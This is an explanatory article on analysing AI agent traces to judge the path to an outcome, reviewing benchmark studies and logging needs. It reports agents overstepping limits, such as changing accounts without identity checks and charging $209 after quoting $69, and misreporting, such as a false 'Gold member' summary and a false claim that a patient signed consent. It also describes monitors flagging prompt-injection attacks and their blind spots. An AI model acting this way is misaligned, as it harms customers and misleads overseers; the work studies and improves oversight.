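# Production trace analysis for AI agents: judging the efficiency, compliance and recoverability of the path to an outcome

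## What does it mean to judge an agent's path as well as its answer?

Production trace analysis is the study of the logs that AI agents generate in real use, to judge how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right. An agent can return a correct answer after wasting effort, breaking a rule or taking an irreversible step. Someone who reads only the answer will miss these problems.

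Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, also defines agents by the tools that let them act. The path matters because a mistaken tool call may delete a file or pay the wrong person, whereas a chatbot's mistake only produces wrong text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that agents also act with less human oversight, which leaves them more room to misread what a user wanted.

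Small error rates compound over long tasks. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* calculates that if each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time. This assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs an error. In practice, agents sometimes do repair their errors, and an analyst can see those repairs in the log.

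### Traces, paths and outcomes

A trace is the time-ordered log of one agent run. It consists of spans, each a timed record of one piece of work, such as a model call or tool call. The terms come from ordinary software operations, where OpenTelemetry is the dominant open standard for such records. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation page *Traces*, a span has a name, a start and end time, attributes (labelled facts, such as a user's ID) and the identifier of its parent span. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier, so software can reassemble them into a tree, with the whole request at the root and smaller operations below it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists information about agents that ordinary tracing does not fully capture, including retrieved passages, stored memories and the stated reasons for a tool call.

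The path is the sequence of steps the agent took (many papers say "trajectory"), and the trace is the record of those steps. The two can differ, so when a step is missing from the trace, the agent may have skipped it or the software may have failed to log it.

The outcome is the agent's final answer together with the final state of the systems it changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the database is a much better test than reading the agent's last message, but it doesn't examine the path the agent took.

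Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about a codebase. In one run, the agent searches the code, reads a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same correct answer from what the model learned in training, without looking anything up. A check on the answer passes both runs, but the second is right only while the code matches what the model remembers, and the answer won't show when the code has changed. Elkoussy and Perez also describe a medical agent that recommends a suitable treatment but skips the required check for contraindications. They hold that in such settings, following the procedure is part of being correct. When the result is wrong, the path can still show where the process broke down, as *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents, observes.

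### Where the practice comes from

Three fields worked out most of the methods before language-model agents existed.

Distributed tracing comes from software operations. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to follow requests through its data centres. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many separate services, so an engineer who saw only the total delay could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper attached an identifier to each traced request, passed it between machines, and recorded the work as a tree of spans. Its designers wanted monitoring to be always on, because odd behaviour is often impossible to reproduce later. To limit the overhead, they recorded only a sample of requests, and found that one in thousands was enough for many purposes. A sample that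 thin suits questions about typical delay, but it will miss most cases of rare rule-breaking.

Google built Dapper to study performance, but its engineers later used it to check whether applications complied with security policies, such as those on encryption. Sigelman and colleagues had not planned for this use, and considered such checks more reassuring than source code audits.

Process mining comes from business administration, where it is used to study the paths of invoices, patients and insurance claims. The *Process Mining Manifesto*, written by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues for an IEEE task force, sets out the field's principles. Analysts start with an event log, in which every event belongs to a case (one customer's claim, say) and to an activity (a defined step, such as "check ticket"). They can use the log to discover how a process really runs, without a prior model.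 If they already have a model of how the process should run, they can compare the log with it, which is called conformance checking. They can also use the log to improve the model, for example by marking bottlenecks based on timestamps. The manifesto's example is a request for compensation, which staff register, examine, check and decide before they pay or refuse. This is close to the work that companies now give to AI customer-service agents.

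*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification, a technique from computer science, as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a stated property. A program called a monitor reads a finite trace and returns a verdict, either online, while the system is running, or offline, from recordings. Leucker and Schallhart argue for three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For example, a rule might forbid anything bad from happening before a certain start-up step. The verdict becomes permanently false if something bad happens first, and permanently true if the start-up step comes first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

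The method uses only observed behaviour, so it doesn't require a model of the system's inner workings. This is a considerable advantage with language models, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

The three lines have since begun to merge. In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, Anderson and Reza (2026) applied conformance checking to OpenTelemetry traces from a small demonstration system of ordinary software. They planted three kinds of departure from the design, sent 100,000 test requests and found that 81,088 of the traces conformed. For AI agents, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies process mining to OpenTelemetry traces to map an agent's workflow. Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in a form of temporal logic, the notation usually used in runtime verification.

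### Efficiency, compliance and recoverability

Efficiency is how little effort the agent uses relative to what it achieves. Effort can mean steps, time, money, the user's attention, or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Compliance is whether the agent's steps followed the rules that applied to them, including rules about order and permission. Recoverability covers both recovery and reversibility. Recovery is the agent noticing and correcting its own error during a run. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action's effects on the outside world, and how much effort or money that would take.

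Recovery depends on what the agent does, while reversibility depends on its environment, so either can be present without the other. An agent may notice immediately that it has emailed the wrong customer but be unable to recall the message. It may also move a document to the wrong folder and never notice, even though a single command would move it back.

Efficiency and compliance are judged differently. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes evaluating how well a process went from verifying whether it met a requirement. Efficiency calls for evaluation. It is a matter of degree, and judging it requires a comparison, often with a known good way of doing the task (a reference path). Compliance mostly calls for verification, with a yes or no for each rule. Wang and colleagues stress that both verdicts depend on the reference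 the analyst applies to the log.

### A refund in eight steps

An invented example shows the three questions at work. A customer asks a company's support agent for a refund of $80, which the company does owe. The company has a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before any refund. The trace records this path:

1. The agent looks up the customer.
2. It opens the wrong order.
3. It opens the right order.
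4. It opens the right order again.
5. It issues an $80 refund.
6. It verifies the customer's identity.
7. It checks the status of the refund.
8. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

The reference path has six steps: look up the customer, verify identity, open the order, issue the refund, check its status, tell the customer.

The outcome is correct. The right person receives the right amount and the closing message is true, so this run would pass tests of both the final answer and the company's database.

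Steps 2 and 4 look inefficient. Opening the wrong order in step 2 contributed nothing to the refund, and reopening the right one in step 4 fetched information the agent already had. Either step may have been reasonable. The customer may have had two recent orders and not said which one they meant, and the second look could have been a sensible check on the amount just before paying. The list of steps alone doesn't show whether this was the case. The late identity check doesn't affect efficiency, since the path would take the same amount of work with steps 5 and 6 swapped.

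Compliance depends on the order of those two steps. The agent broke the rule when it paid before verifying, and the later check could not undo that. The customer happened to be genuine, but the company has the rule for cases where the check fails. A run like this one, which reaches the correct outcome but breaks a required procedure, is a corrupt success. It is easy to overlook because every step of the reference path appears somewhere in the trace, so an analyst who checks only that the required steps are present will find nothing missing.

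The agent recovered from its harmless error but not from its serious one. It opened the wrong order and then the right one, which looks like an error noticed and corrected. It ran the identity check after the premature refund, but nothing in the path suggests that it treated the payment as a mistake. It did not put the refund on hold or report the lapse.

Some steps are easier to reverse than others. Looking up a customer or opening an order leaves nothing to undo. The refund moves money, and whether the company could get it back depends on the payment system, how much time has passed and perhaps the customer's goodwill. Nobody can unsend the closing message. Nothing in this run needs to be reversed, but if the identity check at step 6 had failed, the harm from the early payment would have depended almost entirely on whether the company could still stop it.

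A serious objection to judging paths is that an agent may take a valid approach that the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic says this happens regularly, and advises developers that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid and that it is often better to grade the product than the path. In one airline test, a Claude model used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the user, but the test marked it as a failure. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes evaluating agents stage by stage, makes the same objection to methods that compare every run with a single reference path.

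The objection is a good reason not to treat the reference path as the only correct one. An agent that opened the order, then verified identity, then paid the refund would depart from the six steps above but do nothing wrong. The objection is much weaker when the order of steps is itself the requirement. Anthropic's own sketch of a test for a refund agent checks the final state and lists tool calls that must occur, including identity verification. But the list does not specify an order, so the eight-step path might well satisfy it.

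### How production differs from a benchmark

Production means use by real users. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it is convenient because its designers decide beforehand what counts as success. In tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a program simulates the customer, and the grader compares the final database with the state the designers specified.

Production traffic usually comes with no such answer key. In one table, Anthropic says that monitoring live systems gives "ground truth on how agents actually perform" but "lacks ground truth for grading". Both are true because the log records what the agent did, but nobody has written down what it should have done.

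The tasks also vary, which makes some of the three questions harder to answer than others. The rule about verifying identity applies to every refund, so an analyst can check it on live traces without knowing the right answer to each request. The six-step reference path fits a simple refund, but not one where the customer asks about two orders and then changes their mind. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* therefore recommends comparing calls against an expected sequence in tests before release. For live traffic, it favors checking rules that always hold and tracking shifts in overall patterns such as cost or delay.

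Users also interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in about 5% of turns when they are new and about 9% when they are experienced, according to Anthropic's usage data. About 7% of those interruptions came from people who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 5% from people who changed their requirements midway. A path that stops early or doubles back may therefore result from the user's decision rather than the agent's mistake.

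Finally, an agent's actions in production have real effects. A mistaken refund reaches somebody's bank account, whereas a careful benchmark starts each attempt from a clean copy of its environment, so the same mistake would disappear at the next reset. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and the model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. This figure is an estimate for individual calls, considered apart from the runs they belonged to, and some of the calls may have come from tests.

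Many companies already keep the records that such analysis needs. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* cites a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In that survey, 89% of respondents had some means of observing what their agents do, but only 37.3% ran evaluations on live traffic.

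## How often does a correct outcome hide a bad path?

Published estimates range from under 1% to 83% of successful runs. The models differ, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count as a bad path. All the estimates come from benchmark runs, not deployment.

Most of them rely on tau-bench or its successor, tau2-bench. Both cover an airline and an online shop, and tau2-bench adds a phone company. Each agent receives a written policy, but the graders mainly compare databases. According to *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, tau-bench's designers noted that an agent could therefore process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still reach the correct outcome.

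### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of Amadeus, a travel technology company, set out to measure how often a correct outcome hides a bad path. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts everything an agent does into reading, writing and communicating. Reading means fetching information, such as a customer's booking, and an auditor asks whether the agent was authorized to see it. Writing means changing data, for example by cancelling a flight, and the auditor asks whether the policy allowed the change and whether anyone can undo it. Communicating means sending messages to the user, and the auditor asks whether the messages are true.

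Four integrity checks then compare these activities with one another and with the policy:

- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions obey the rules?
- Policy faithfulness: did the agent describe the rules correctly?
- Execution consistency: did the agent's account of its actions match the tool calls it made?
- Data faithfulness: did the prices, dates and other details in its messages match what the tools returned?

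Suppose an airline charges $50 to change a booking. An agent that changes the date without the required confirmation fails on policy compliance. If it tells the customer beforehand that changes are free, it fails on policy faithfulness. If it charges the $50 and then says there was no fee, it fails on execution consistency. If it misquotes the original fare, it fails on data faithfulness.

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's direct questions. Cao and colleagues count a success as corrupt if it fails any of the six checks. This definition covers more than breaking a required procedure, so an agent that takes all the right steps but misstates a baggage allowance also has a corrupt success.

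GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the retail and airline tasks of tau-bench four times. GPT-5 was also the LLM judge for the six checks, so it graded its own runs as well as those of the other two models.

In retail, 79 of every 100 GPT-5 runs reached the correct outcome, and 58 of those also passed all six checks. The other 21 were corrupt, which is about 27% of the 79. The last column below gives this percentage for each model and domain.

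| Model and domain | Correct outcome | Correct outcome, all six checks passed | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

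The six checks also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcomes alone but came well behind it once the checks applied. Consistency across repeated attempts fell even more. GPT-5 reached the correct outcome on all four attempts for 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violation for only 24%. For Mistral-Large-3, the share fell from 46% to 3%.

To test the judge, Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that it had marked as corrupt: 32 by GPT-5, 36 by Kimi-K2-Thinking and 63 by Mistral-Large-3. They agreed with the judge on 124. The review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it gives no estimate of how many violations the judge missed.

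In many of the 131 runs, the problem was what the agent said. It misstated policy in 58 runs and gave false data in 37, and some runs had both faults. Only 50 runs involved a breach of policy in the agent's actions or decisions, and some of those breaches were improper offers or needless transfers to a human. The three models had about 296 airline successes in total, so roughly 17% of successes included such a breach, compared with 44% that counted as corrupt for any reason.

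False statements can do damage even in runs that get full marks. In one run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card, and the agent charged $209 without asking again. The run got full marks because the upgrade was part of the expected solution. In another run, a customer with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed the correct status, but still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human colleague taking over. This run also got full marks because nothing in the database had changed. A colleague who trusted the summary could have granted compensation the customer was not due.

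Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when the tool had returned 11 pm. In the same run, the system rejected the travel certificate the customer had chosen, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. The final database matched the expected one here too.

### AgentPex

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) look for violations of the agent's own instructions. Their Microsoft Research tool, AgentPex, relies on the many checkable rules already in an agent's prompt. A language model reads the prompt and the tool descriptions and lists every directive it finds, using words such as "always", "never" and "must" as clues. The model is instructed to extract only what the text states and to return an empty list if it finds no directives.

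The extracted rules cover the form and content of the agent's messages, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and the values allowed in a tool call. AgentPex also uses the customer's request to predict a plan and a final state. It then calls the language model again to score the trace from 0 to 100 on each kind of rule and on both predictions. For one airline run, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about messages and 36 about the order of steps. Sharma and colleagues compared ten sampled rules with the prompts they came from and found that nine were accurate and one was missing a condition.

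Their main example is a customer with seven flight reservations who suspects that some are duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up all seven, pointed out the days with overlapping flights, and cancelled the two reservations that the customer chose. The run earned a perfect score on tau2-bench but only 85 out of 100 from AgentPex, which recorded three kinds of fault:

- The agent made four subjective or overly polite remarks, such as that the itinerary "now makes more sense".
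- It sent four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the prompt forbids.
- It did not look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

An agent that leaves out the confirmation departs from the plan AgentPex predicted, but it doesn't break a written rule. The extra step is a sensible precaution, which Sharma and colleagues defend because tool calls can fail silently.

The full experiment covered 424 tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

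Most of the recorded violations were minor. Putting text and a tool call in the same message made up 449 of 723 instances, across 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If all 128 runs contained this fault, at most 12 of the 58 perfect-score runs avoided it and at least 46 had it, so a single rule about message format would account for nearly all of the 83%. In another 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its message instead of using the required calculator. In the published example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

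The violations by o4-mini were fewer but more serious. Seven times it changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. That count covers all of its runs, successful or not, so some of the seven may not be corrupt successes. It also had the best average score for the order of steps, at 80.6 against 59.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because it never combined text with a tool call. A company that chose its agent by that average would have picked the only one of the three models that skipped identity checks.

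### Why the two rates are not comparable

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of bad paths behind good results was three times GPT-5's in these studies, but the rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different checks. Cao and colleagues apply six checks to each run, while AgentPex can apply more than a hundred rules, and a longer list gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent obeys each rule 99% of the time, and its lapses are independent. About 6% of its runs would break at least one of six rules, but 63% would break at least one of a hundred.

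Neither rate accounts for severity. A $140 overcharge and a single unanswered question each make a success corrupt, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In the AgentPex figure, a chatty remark is enough to count against a run. The studies also sampled runs differently. Sharma and colleagues selected 50 runs per domain for each model, aiming for a success rate of about 35%, and included the phone company tasks, which the other study left out.

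### Later measurements

Newer models have since replaced all six models in these studies. The broadest later test, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), ran 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on helping patients obtain care. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones. The agent has to deal with clinics, insurers and suppliers, and needs the patient's consent before sharing any records. As the agent takes each action, software checks whether the agent had permission, whether it had confirmed the facts it relied on, and whether the case prohibited the action. An LLM translates the agent's requests into a form the software can process, but no LLM decides the grade.

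Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). That share was 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 36% for Claude Opus 5, and 40% each for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. As in tau-bench, counting rule violations changed the ranking. Kimi K3 fell from fourth on outcomes alone to joint seventh. The differences between the leading models are uncertain because there were so few cases.

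In the patient cases, successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that broke none. Even when the same model worked on the same case, the rule-breaking run was about six steps longer. These results don't fit Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that agents might skip steps to save time or tokens.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much either. Agents that had read a guide on consent still had a permission fault in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that had not. Giving agents a valid route helped much more. When Vasudevan and colleagues did this for two of the models, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This means both models often failed to find a valid route themselves, though they could usually follow one.

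In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter, and Claude Opus 5 got his consent to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance member number. It also falsely told the clinic that he had signed a consent covering the evaluation. A check of the final state would have found the evaluation properly booked. The cases all come from one platform, and without a human comparison, it is unclear how often human advocates break the same rules.

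Other researchers look at runs that end correctly and count only the changes an agent made without first looking up something the policy requires. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced this measure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives the *Near-Miss* result for tau2-bench airline tasks as 8% to 17% of all calls that changed data. For an agent without added safeguards, *PolicyGuide* (2026) later reported 25.4% for airline tasks, 47.6% for a set of retail tasks and zero for phone company tasks. These are shares of calls, not of runs, and they depend on how many lookups the policy requires before each change.

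The lowest figures come from *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which uses automatic rule checks to train agents. Only 1 of 152 successful airline runs broke a rule when a gate blocked forbidden calls, and 10 of 189 did without the gate. The rates are low because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run also fails on its outcome. Some other models and tasks have higher rates. Another team found violations in 17 of 98 successful airline runs by a Gemma model. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions, 71 of 570 successes (12%) contained a violation.

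Outcome checks therefore work best for rules about what an agent may write to the database. They are much weaker for rules about what the agent must look up first, whom it must ask and what it tells people. The higher estimates mostly come from studies that include such rules.

### Should graders judge outcomes or paths?

Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because it worries that strict graders punish creativity. Outcome checks can also catch violations that a reader of the trace overlooks. Im describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. The run failed a comparison with the expected database, but an LLM judge passed it after reading the smooth, polite conversation.

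Much of what AgentPex reports supports judging agents by their results. A customer loses nothing when an agent writes a sentence and calls a tool in the same message, or adds two fares correctly without a calculator. Sharma and colleagues themselves ask whether such behavior is a feature or a bug, and suggest that prompts separate mandatory rules from optional guidance.

The argument is much weaker for the $209 charge, the wheelchair clinic and the skipped identity checks. In the first two, the final state doesn't show the harm. A database can record that a customer paid $209, but his agreement to pay $69 exists only in the conversation, so a better outcome test would have to take that figure from the path. A correct result for a genuine customer doesn't excuse skipping the identity checks, just as it didn't in the refund example.

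Outcome graders can also misjudge valid but unexpected routes. In one tau-bench task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. It got full marks because the database was unchanged, but it would have scored zero if it had made the booking.

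Mistral-Large-3 also got full marks on this task, although it invented a flight and agreed to the forbidden cancellation. The conversation ended before it could carry out the cancellation.

Cao and colleagues identify three flaws in the benchmark here. Its designers had not considered that an agent might offer a new booking. Its grading methods conflict because the written criteria require only that the original reservation stay untouched, while the database comparison penalizes any change. The simulated customer can also cut the agent off. This last flaw adds false entries to Cao and colleagues' own tallies, because an agent that runs out of turns looks as if it has broken a promise, but they describe these cases as few.

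Outcome graders can also contain mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which the agent made all the expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. The grader failed the run because the final message did not contain the number 1628, although the correct answer to the customer's question was $708.

Anthropic cites a similar case in defense of creative agents, in which an agent found a loophole in a flight-booking task. The agent's solution failed on tau2-bench too, which mainly grades outcomes. The underlying problem is a grader that accepts only one answer, whether that is a sequence of steps or a final database state.

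Path graders can avoid this by checking rules instead of a fixed sequence of steps. In the patient cases, an agent may take any route that respects the permissions and prohibitions and relies on confirmed facts. Some requirements also have several acceptable end states. *AgentLens* (2026), which takes a different approach for coding agents, classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce working code. It separates these from efficient but unusual runs, which a simple comparison with known good paths would have marked down. Anthropic's guide also allows for judging paths, since it tells developers not to take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

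Both kinds of grading depend on rules that have one clear meaning. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the tau2-bench policies clause by clause and found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks have more than one defensible answer. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade to a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Without these seven tasks, GPT-5's success rate rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the rates for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 rise by less than one percentage point.

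The same ambiguity affects any count of violations, because a strict reader will see breaches that a lenient one does not. But it probably does not explain most of the corrupt successes. Cao found no affected tasks in retail, where the shop's software blocks the doubtful actions, yet the shares of corrupt successes there were similar to or higher than those in the airline domain.

A newer version of the benchmark, tau3-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. One task now allows the upgrade-then-change route, while another forbids it. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy instead, which would settle the question for every task.

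## What must a log record before the path can be judged?

The record of a tool call can hold about ten kinds of information, and each supports a different judgment about the path. The table below shows a full record of step 5 of the refund run, in which the agent paid the customer $80 before verifying their identity. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry for step 5 |
|---|---|
| Trace and span identifiers | Run 4471, span 5 |
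| Parent span | The model call that requested the refund |
| Start and end time | 14:03:07 to 14:03:09 |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund, order 2209, $80 |
| Result | Accepted, refund number 318 |
| Error | None |
| Tokens | 1,900 read and 60 written by the parent model call |
| Model and prompt version | Support model 3, prompt 12 |
| Permission in force | Refunds up to $100, after an identity check |
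| State before | Order paid, customer unverified |
| State after | Refund pending, customer unverified |

The trace identifier marks the eight steps as parts of one run. A busy support service may handle hundreds of refunds at once. Without the identifier, an analyst couldn't add up what the run cost or tell whether an identity check logged at 14:03 was for this customer or another.

The parent span shows which piece of work a call was part of. Step 4 of the trace is a second lookup of the same order. If each lookup has its own model call as its parent, the agent requested the lookup twice. If both have the same parent, the software may have automatically repeated the request, and in that case prompting the agent to make fewer calls would not help.

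The order of the steps is enough to show that the agent paid too early. Clock times are needed to measure delays and to check rules with a time limit, such as one that makes an identity check valid for only 15 minutes. The log must record when each step started and ended, because an agent can send several calls at once. If the identity check started just before the refund but finished after it, it would look as if the agent had obeyed the rule in a log with only start times.

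The arguments and results of each call show what the agent asked for and what it got back. Without the order numbers, nobody could tell that step 2 opened a different order from step 3, or that step 4 repeated step 3. Without the result of step 6, the analyst would know that the agent ran an identity check but not whether the customer passed it. The error field matters for judging efficiency too, because if step 3 had timed out, opening the order again in step 4 would have been a sensible recovery.

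Token counts are recorded for each model call, so an analyst needs the parent span to connect them to the refund. Two runs with the same eight steps can differ greatly in cost if one agent rereads a long conversation before every step. The model and prompt versions help explain a violation. If the company added the identity rule in prompt 13 and this run used prompt 12, the payment still broke company policy, but nobody had told the agent about the rule.

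The permission field lets a reviewer tell a breach from an authorized exception. A manager might have waived the identity check for this customer, and a log without permissions would look the same either way. Recording the state before and after the call helps the reviewer judge whether the action can be reversed. A pending refund may be easier to stop than a settled one. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, the old address can't be restored from a log that holds only the new one.

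### What existing tools record

Wang and colleagues surveyed agent logging tools and found that they usually record inputs, results and running costs, but less often record permissions or the agent's reasoning. Software can observe a tool call's input and result as they pass through, but someone has to design the link between a permission and the action it allowed. If a log omits such evidence, later analysis can't faithfully recover it. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference and should carry less weight than a record.

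OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for basic fields, including the kind of operation (such as a model call or a tool call), the model, the token counts, the tool's name and the type of error. Software that follows them can send traces to any compatible monitoring product. Prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results are optional because they can be long and sensitive, so a trace can follow the conventions and still omit details such as the $80.

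The conventions for naming log fields have been slow to stabilize. The monitoring company Coralogix documents a setup for Claude models in which developers opt in to a version of the conventions labelled "latest experimental". Analysts may have to rewrite their queries when field names change.

Anthropic adopted the OpenTelemetry standard for its own platform, launching export as a beta on October 14, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The export covers ordinary requests to Claude models and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the company's agent service. Developers can collect spans from Anthropic's software libraries in seven programming languages, or have the platform send them to a destination of their choice.

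A separate export, off by default, covers agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit based on Claude Code. Each tool call has its own span, which contains one span for the wait for permission and another for the execution, so an analyst can tell whether a delay came from the tool or from the person approving the call. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's spans sit under the call that started it, so the whole chain appears in one trace.

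For Cowork, another of its agent products, Anthropic also logs whether the user approved or rejected an action, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions. This covers part of the permission field in the refund record. But the identity rule belongs to the company that gives the refund, so its developers have to log that rule and any waiver themselves.

### Replaying recorded runs through rule checkers

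Leaving permissions out of a log measurably limits automatic rule checking. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing benchmark logs contain enough information for such checking. They passed recorded runs from two security benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for rules written in temporal logic, and didn't run any agents themselves.

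The first set contained 6,899 runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, some with malicious instructions and some without. The second was STAC, a collection of 483 runs in which a series of ordinary-looking calls ends in a harmful one. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval earlier in the run before a certain kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
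- committing money
- sending data to others
- changing a device or its settings

The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%) and 347 of the 483 STAC runs (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to select runs for human review but not to block actions automatically.

The false alarms are largely due to information missing from the logs. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only six of the STAC runs did. A rule that requires an earlier approval will flag every risky action if the log contains no approvals, so a simple list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo. The choice of software made no difference on STAC, where three other monitors flagged the same 347 runs as MonPoly.

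Kekatos and colleagues hid parts of the AgentDojo banking logs, then restored them one at a time to find out what each field contributes. The table shows the results for one payment rule.

| Information available to the monitor | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient, compared with earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
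| Also approvals | Impossible to test: none in 1,545 runs | Impossible to test |
| Also clock times and state | Impossible to test: no timestamps | Impossible to test |

Given the recipient, the monitor could clear payments to people already in the customer's account history. This cut false alarms by nearly half but also caused the monitor to miss some attacks. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, so the two percentages in the last column are rough. In a pool of 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the same change removed 75 false alarms.

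The last two rows do not test the main expected benefit of richer logs. Kekatos and colleagues showed, using logs they wrote themselves, that clock times can change a verdict. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule language can express a time limit, but not how many real violations such rules would catch.

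The monitor also had to infer each action's type from the tool's name. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval and so misread the names of several Slack tools. This and one other naming error lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 61.6%. In one STAC run, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The monitor counted the first call as an approval, although a tool's name doesn't show who approved what.

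AgentDojo's simulated user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so adding an approval field would not have been enough. Tau-bench has about seven user messages per run, and its policy requires confirmation before changes. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. All of these approvals were in the conversation and none of the benchmark's 26 tools records one, so an analyst with only the tool calls would have missed them all.

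About 89% of the tau-bench runs included a change to data, and roughly four in ten of those had no approval that the search could find. Some of these agents may have broken the policy. In other runs, the customer may have agreed in words the search did not match. If the log recorded each approval as a separate entry linked to the proposed change, a reviewer could tell these cases apart.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, type of action, object, recipient, source of the information, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. The list suits compliance and reversibility better than efficiency because it omits tokens, errors and the model version, which an analyst would need to explain why a run was expensive.

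### How good is the trace itself?

No standard measure yet exists for how complete or accurate an agent's trace is. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, sorts the available measures by maturity. Established measures cover whether sources support an agent's claims, how often attacks succeed, and how often policies are violated. Measures for finding the step that caused a failure are partly established. Four measures of the trace itself have only been proposed and have no agreed definitions.

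Trace completeness would be the share of real events that appear in the log. It is hard to measure because the missing events left no record. A researcher could run an agent in a test system that logs everything and compare the ordinary log with the full one, but this would not directly measure how many events are lost in production.

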